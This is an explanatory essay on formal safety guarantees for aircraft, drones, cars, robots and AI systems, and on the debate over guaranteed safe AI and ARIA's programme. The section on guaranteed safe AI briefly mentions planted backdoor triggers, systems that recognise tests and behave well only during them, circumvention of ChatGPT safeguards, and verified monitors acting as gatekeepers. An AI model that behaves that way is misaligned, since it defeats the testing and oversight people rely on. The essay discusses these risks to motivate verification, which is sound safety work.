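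The designers had anticipated a faulty unit. The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2, and checked all three units for consistency. If unit 1 or 2 deviated sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could act on it.

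In contract terms, the algorithm guaranteed that one faulty unit would not move the aircraft, assuming that the unit's false readings would not recur at exactly that interval. The assumption failed, and the algorithm worked as its designers had specified. The ATSB reports that investigators examined the three computers and found identical, uncorrupted software and no faults related to the accident.

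The correct information was available throughout because two of the three units were right. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the faulty unit reports 50. The average of that unit and a good one is 26 degrees, but the median of all three is 2. The autopilot's command channel did use the median, and the autopilot disconnected within two seconds of the first bad data. The flight-control computers kept operating and, two minutes later, pitched the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the computers commanded a second.

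Auto GCAS also overrides the pilot, but only when it predicts an imminent collision. A false alarm from either system can cause harm, which is why Skoog's first criterion allows a manoeuvre only if there is reasonable certainty that it will not make things worse. On Flight 72, doing nothing would have been safe because the aircraft was in level flight, seven miles up, with an alert crew.

Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that showed this kind of fault. It later redesigned the algorithm, as *ATSB's Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes. The new version still averages units 1 and 2 but no longer uses the 1.2-second memory. If one unit's readings oscillate or disagree with the others, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight.

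### NASA's run-time assurance on drones

NASA's later work puts more emphasis on checking data before a monitor acts on it. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* traces the development from Auto GCAS to the ASTM standard and then to a drone architecture with several monitors, each responsible for one hazard such as terrain, other aircraft or a boundary. An integrity manager replaces the standard's input manager, and a second switch selects the response when the data becomes unreliable.

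Several monitors can call for different manoeuvres at once. For example, the quickest way to avoid a hill may lead into forbidden airspace. Hook and Skoog's design compares the consequences of each violation and responds to the worst, prioritising people over the vehicle. Someone has to rank the consequences in advance, and the ranking becomes part of the contract.

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes a system that NASA tested in simulation and on small drones in flight. The system runs separately from a commercial autopilot and can order the drone to hold its position, return or land. One component, Safeguard, keeps the drone inside a marked area. It computes five times a second where the drone would hit the ground if the drone lost all power, and issues a critical warning before that point can cross the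 boundary.

The fallback for this boundary is to cut the power. A drone flying at 10 m/s and a height of 50 m would fall for about 3.2 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, land 32 m away. Because it also travels 2 m between checks, it must turn back or shut down at least 34 m from the edge. The guarantee protects people outside the area but not the drone, and it holds even if the autopilot and every motor fail.

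Other parts of the system have weaker support. A probabilistic model estimates the chance of losing control from the state of the batteries, motors and autopilot, and a table selects an action based on this chance and the likely harm on the ground. NASA's own experts chose the probabilities that link these subsystems to a loss of control, so the result can be a sensible rule for when to land but is not a measured accident risk.

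### Distance contracts for cars

Drones can often avoid people by staying inside a fence, but a car must share the road with drivers it does not control. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines the distance a car must keep to avoid causing a collision, provided other drivers behave within stated limits.

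For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½Aρ² + (v₁ + Aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ is the leader's speed and ρ is the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted case, in which the leader brakes at its maximum rate B while the follower accelerates at A until it responds, and then brakes at only b.

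Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The follower travels 10.25 m before it responds and another 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The leader stops in 25 m, so the required distance is 40.4 m. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 22 m.

If the leader is stationary, the last term disappears and the formula becomes the one that Mitsch and colleagues proved for a ground robot. Accounting for the leader's motion lets the cars drive closer together, but it adds an assumption about how fast the leader can stop. If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, a follower 40.4 m behind that brakes at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 14 m/s.

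Under RSS, the follower is not at fault for this crash, because the leader braked harder than the assumed limit. A stationary car hit from behind has also met its contract. RSS therefore covers the accidents a car causes, but passengers also care about accidents that others cause. A designer can cover more cases by assuming harder braking ahead, but this requires a larger gap, which in dense traffic encourages other drivers to cut in and shorten it again.

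IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in a set of common traffic situations. These include how hard a vehicle ahead may brake and how fast a pedestrian may move. The standard leaves the numerical limits to developers and regulators. Two companies can therefore both follow it and keep different distances, so it is important that they publish the values they use.

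*Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving* (Liebenwein, 2018) computes contracts from reachable sets instead of using a single formula. The method divides a road network into local pieces, such as a junction, and writes contracts between them, which avoids analysing a whole city at once. An optimiser then searches for traffic that would break a contract, and the method recomputes the contract to cover it. The experiments included Manhattan's road network. This search finds weaknesses in the assumptions, but only within the types of behaviour that the traffic model can produce.

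### Industrial robots and people

Factories have used a similar distance rule for robot arms. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025 that incorporates earlier guidance on robots working near people. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The protective distance is the sum of

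- how far the person can walk until the robot has stopped,
- how far the robot moves before it starts to brake,
- how far it moves while braking, and
- allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before detection.

If the installation does not measure the person's speed, the usual assumption is that the person moves straight toward the robot at 1.6 m/s. An arm moving at 2 m/s with the wall robot's brakes and delay needs 0.1 s to react and 1 s to stop. In this time the person covers 1.76 m and the robot 1.2 m, so the required distance is 2.96 m before the allowances. At 0.25 m/s, the same arm needs only 0.4 m. An installation can therefore slow the robot as someone approaches and stop it only when the person comes very close.

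The rule assumes that people walk, but people in a hurry move faster. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 3.3 m while the arm stops, so 2.96 m would be too little. Fences and locked gates work however people move, but they prevent a robot and a worker from sharing a task. The rule also assumes that stopping is safe, which is true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of a walking humanoid.

### Safety functions that learn

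The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that can change through machine learning, before they are sold. Manufacturers may assess many other machines themselves. Under the 2023 text, as corrected that year, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027.

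The regulation also forbids a machine from acting outside its defined task and the space in which it may move. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year.

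These requirements favour designs in which a fixed filter checks the actions of a learning policy. If a neural network proposes movements and a conventional monitor enforces the protective distance, the network does not perform the safety function, so on a plain reading the machine avoids the special category. A monitor that keeps learning puts the machine in that category. A monitor that engineers train in the factory and then freeze is harder to classify, because its behaviour was learned but no longer changes.

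### What a service record can establish

Flight 72 exposed a flaw in the algorithm that the designers' peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed. The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, but the sensors worked in nearly all those hours, so the figure is weak evidence that the algorithm handled faulty data safely. The fault that produced the spikes occurred three times in 128 million hours of unit operation, and one of the three led to an accident. The same unit on the same aircraft had produced spikes in 2006 without upsetting the flight, so the record contained a warning two years before anyone was hurt.

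Even a perfect record is usually too short to prove the level of safety required in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues put the limit for the worst failures at about one per billion flight hours. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, showing this at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, over a hundred times the A330 and A340 record. Regulators therefore also need analysis of the design.

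Accidents that a system prevented are hard to count because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In 2012, Edwards Air Force Base published a forecast that Auto GCAS would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life. AFRL's count has already passed the forecast for people, but each save depends on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot was disoriented and might have recovered a second later. Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to intervene, which reduces nuisance interventions and also makes the count more credible, because fewer saves are doubtful than if it acted early.

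A count of saves also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and any it caused. Comparing accident rates before and after its introduction would include both, but training, missions and flying hours change over the same years. Fitting the system to randomly chosen aircraft would allow a fairer comparison, but few air forces would leave it off the others once they believed it saved lives.

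Software updates further weaken the record as evidence. The 28 million hours were flown with the old angle-of-attack algorithm. Qantas's A330s had all received its replacement by November 2009, which started with no service history. Confidence in the new software depended at first on reviews, simulations and tests, the same kinds of evidence that had failed to reveal the original flaw.

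## Which assumptions the guarantees rest on, and how far guarantees can reach

The software on Qantas Flight 72 met its specification, but the accident happened because an assumption about sensor errors was false. Li and colleagues, whose survey supplied the general form of a guarantee in the first section, studied which assumptions researchers state and which they leave out. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time assurance, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand.

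They then tagged each assumption with one or more subjects. For example, a deadline for processing a camera image concerns both timing and perception. The table groups the 637 tags.

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags | Wall robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations for distance and speed describe the robot |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The wall stands still |
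| Physical conditions | 18.7% | The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The measured distance is within 0.1 m of the true one |

Safety was the most common guarantee, making up 27% of the guarantee tags. Feasibility, meaning that a valid command or plan exists, made up 19%, and recovery after a fault made up only 4%.

### What the papers leave out

Many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in one of a stated set of states. Li and colleagues would prefer guarantees that hold wherever the system starts, but limited brakes or motors often make this impossible, as when the wall robot starts too close to the wall to stop. More practically, they advise authors to report the shape and size of the starting set and how the guarantee changes with its size.

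Safety guarantees rest on perception assumptions less often than guarantees of feasibility or performance do, although a missed obstacle can obviously cause a collision. One paper in the survey states a sensing assumption exactly, requiring that at most k of any m successive measurements go missing. If the wall robot measures its distance every 0.1 s and at most 2 of any 10 measurements go missing, it never waits more than 0.3 s for a reading. At 2 m/s it travels 0.6 m in that time. The survey recommends stating such limits on noise, delays and missed detections, and showing how the guarantee changes as the limits tighten or loosen.

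Most papers treat a neural network like any other function and state no assumptions specific to it. They could report how sharply its output can change with its input, or the range of conditions in which it should operate. Many papers also replace random errors with a fixed worst-case bound, which hides how likely errors are to exceed the bound. Li and colleagues recommend stating a confidence level for the data collection and a separate risk of failure during operation. The test of 59 clean runs described earlier has this form.

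The survey has several weaknesses. Its broadest tag, "system abstraction", makes up 35.5% of all tags and may include assumptions that belong under sensing or neural networks. The researchers searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favoured work on modelling and verification over work on perception. They also acknowledge that authors may omit assumptions to save space, so the gaps may not exist in deployed systems. Sensing and perception account for 8.5% of tags, which is about 54 tags, or one for every two papers. A paper may need only one clear assumption about sensing, so the low share does not by itself prove neglect.

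### Contracts for learned perception

Engineers can address the perception gap by writing a contract for the perception component. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, explains why this is difficult. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,000 possible values, and nobody can write a formula for the ones that show a lane marking. Specifying the camera and the network together is much easier because their combined output is an estimate of the car's position, which an engineer can compare with the true position.

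A perception contract therefore relates true states to estimated states and leaves the images out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates M(x) for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** In a stated region and under a stated range of conditions, such as light levels, every estimate lies in M(x).
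- **Correctness:** The system stays safe even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(x) at every step.

For the wall robot, M(d) could be the interval from d − 0.1 m to d + 0.1 m, and the 1.3 m rule from the section on contracts then provides correctness. If both conditions hold, and the region contains every state the robot can reach, the whole system is safe. A crude limit on the reachable states is enough to begin with, such as that the robot is inside the building and below its top speed, so the argument need not be circular even though those states depend on the perception component.

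Standard reachability methods can prove correctness, since the network no longer appears in the problem, but showing conformance requires data. Li, Yang and colleagues simulated an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point, and must stay inside a narrowing corridor as brightness and sun angle vary. Their algorithm fits an error bound to 40,000 sampled estimates and computes everywhere the aircraft could go. If the aircraft could leave the corridor, the algorithm divides the starting states into smaller groups, discards the lighting conditions with the largest errors and tries again.

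After 12 rounds, the correctness proof succeeded for the remaining conditions. Some of the conditions the algorithm had discarded had nearly normal brightness, but glare from the sun made the runway hard to recognise. In 8 of 10 simulated landings under discarded conditions, the aircraft left the corridor.

### What a conformance test establishes

The proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but the contract covered only 92.4% of the samples. A standard inequality limits how far the true share can fall below the measured one. With n samples and probability at least 1 − δ,

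true share ≥ measured share − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 40,000 samples and δ = 0.1%, the last term is 0.9 percentage points, so the true share is at least 91.5%. This bound strictly holds only if the engineers fixed the contract before taking the samples. The algorithm fits the contract and measures its coverage on the same data, so measuring coverage on fresh samples would give a sounder figure.

In 30 further landings under the accepted conditions, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract, which leaves about 14 violations per landing. The aircraft stayed in the corridor every time, although in one landing it left the reachable region calculated for the proof. The proof therefore does not cover these landings, and 30 successes alone are compatible with a failure risk of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence. A wider contract would cover more estimates, but the correctness proof might then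 fail. For a racing drone with less reliable perception, the target coverage was only 70%.

The measured share also applies only to images like the sampled ones. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on perception contracts had not examined what happens when the images change. Their method builds a model that gives a range for the probability of each perception error, then calculates the highest risk of failure within those ranges. Engineers then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the ranges.

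Suppose the model allows the wall robot's camera to overestimate the distance in 2–6% of images. If the camera does so in 40 of 1,000 images from a new warehouse, the true rate is almost certainly within that range. With 60 overestimates, the chance that the true rate is within the range is about even, and with 100 it is practically zero. The result is a nested guarantee, such as a 99% probability that the model fits the warehouse and, if it does, at most a 5% risk of failure. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and a simulated car that climbs a hill using a camera.

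During operation the robot knows only the estimate, so it needs to apply the contract in reverse, from the estimate to the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) learns a function that maps each estimate to an error bound the controller can use. For example, if the error is at most 10% of the true distance, a reading of 1.3 m means the wall is between 1.18 and 1.44 m away. A robot that needs 1.2 m to stop must therefore brake. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also works back from an estimate to the states that could have produced it, and uses them to correct the perception component.

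### Guaranteed safe AI

Estimating a position is a narrow task with a measurable right answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. The approach combines a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it does not. For the wall robot, these are the equations of motion, the requirement that d is at least 0, and the theorem prover.

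Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI's evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could plant a hidden behaviour that testers have almost no chance of finding without its trigger, and a deceptive system could recognise tests and behave well only during them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

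### Disagreement about the world model

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which would be very hard to collect. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds) objects to proposals to prove biological safety because biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, and because a proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond current methods.

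Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that the laws of physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They respond by including uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 95% would require an ε of about 0.005%, and nobody knows how to establish such a figure for a model of an economy or a human body.

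One suggested model of human behaviour permits a whole set of actions without predicting which one a person will choose. The ground-robot proofs model pedestrians this way, which works because the robot can satisfy its contract by stopping. An AI that gives advice may have no comparable fallback. If the model allows people to react to an answer in any way, almost no useful answer can be proved harmless.

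Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models are possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have one. But a plan has to work only along the path the AI chooses, while a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also exist only as network weights that a verifier cannot use. A stronger argument for formal models is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This helps people find false assumptions, but it does not make the resulting guarantee strong.

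Recent work on learned models supports some of the critics' caution. Yu's review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a system is safe. For example, the learned quadrotor model described earlier met its coverage target under one policy even though it had the wrong sign for one motor. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a more optimistic view and proposes that agents learn models whose errors engineers can measure and analyse formally.

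### Disagreement about specifying harm

A formal specification is practical when the harm can be measured physically, as with a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to tell what it believes. In many cases, the proposal therefore relies on simpler substitutes for harm, such as a limit on how dangerous a newly designed molecule may be. The guarantee then covers the substitute, and someone has to judge how well it represents the harm.

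Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe. They prove that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot also match or exceed human ability on every task. A designer can still have a safe and trusted system by accepting that it will fail at some tasks people can do, so the result does not rule out safety contracts for narrow tasks.

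In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, a worst-case result meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. In a discussion of Dickson's article, a defender of formal verification answers a related argument by saying that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify arbitrary ones.

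### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's programme

The same defender predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that this would make many safety applications possible. The prediction about theorem proving has come true, and AI can now do much of the laborious work of writing formal proofs. A small trusted program can check each proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

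No similar program can check whether a model fits the world. An AI might prove the wall robot's theorem in seconds, but someone still has to measure how well the brakes work on a wet floor. AI can also help write models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could draft them as readable programs for experts to review. The experts would still need data to test the models against.

These changes have altered Safeguarded AI, the main public programme for guaranteed safe AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes an early phase in which nine teams worked on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for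 the programme. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), saying that general models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that effort to software tools for modelling and proof. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now considers timely international agreement less likely. She also expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, so people will have to examine them carefully. The plan therefore includes tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

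ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, such as energy grids, and made cybersecurity its first priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to prove the security of production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes eight-week sprints that let teams adjust their goals as AI improves. Theoretical work continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists one project on supermartingale certificates, a probabilistic counterpart of the barrier certificates described earlier. The programme ends in late 2027.

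### The scope of the task

The two sides agree most about software. A program is much easier to model than a human body, because the rules of its programming language determine what each line should do. Ammann cites a US defence project in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because people who gave up general AI for verified tools would be at a competitive disadvantage.

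Even in cybersecurity, a proof covers only the behaviour in the specification. A verified firewall can block every unauthorised connection, but it cannot stop an employee from revealing a password. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) makes the limited claim that removing whole classes of software attack would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. It does not say that physical modelling had failed. But the programme will now mainly test guarantees in an area where accurate models are relatively easy to build, so success there would be little evidence against Dickson's objection, which concerns biology, chemistry and the wider physical world.

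For physical systems, Ammann still envisions a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify as a unit, much like the ASTM architecture. A general AI could be the main controller if the monitor checked everything it did. For example, the AI might manage a battery on an electricity grid while a verified monitor kept the voltage within limits, whatever the AI requested. If the same AI also sent advice to the grid's operators, the proof would not cover what the operators did after reading that advice.
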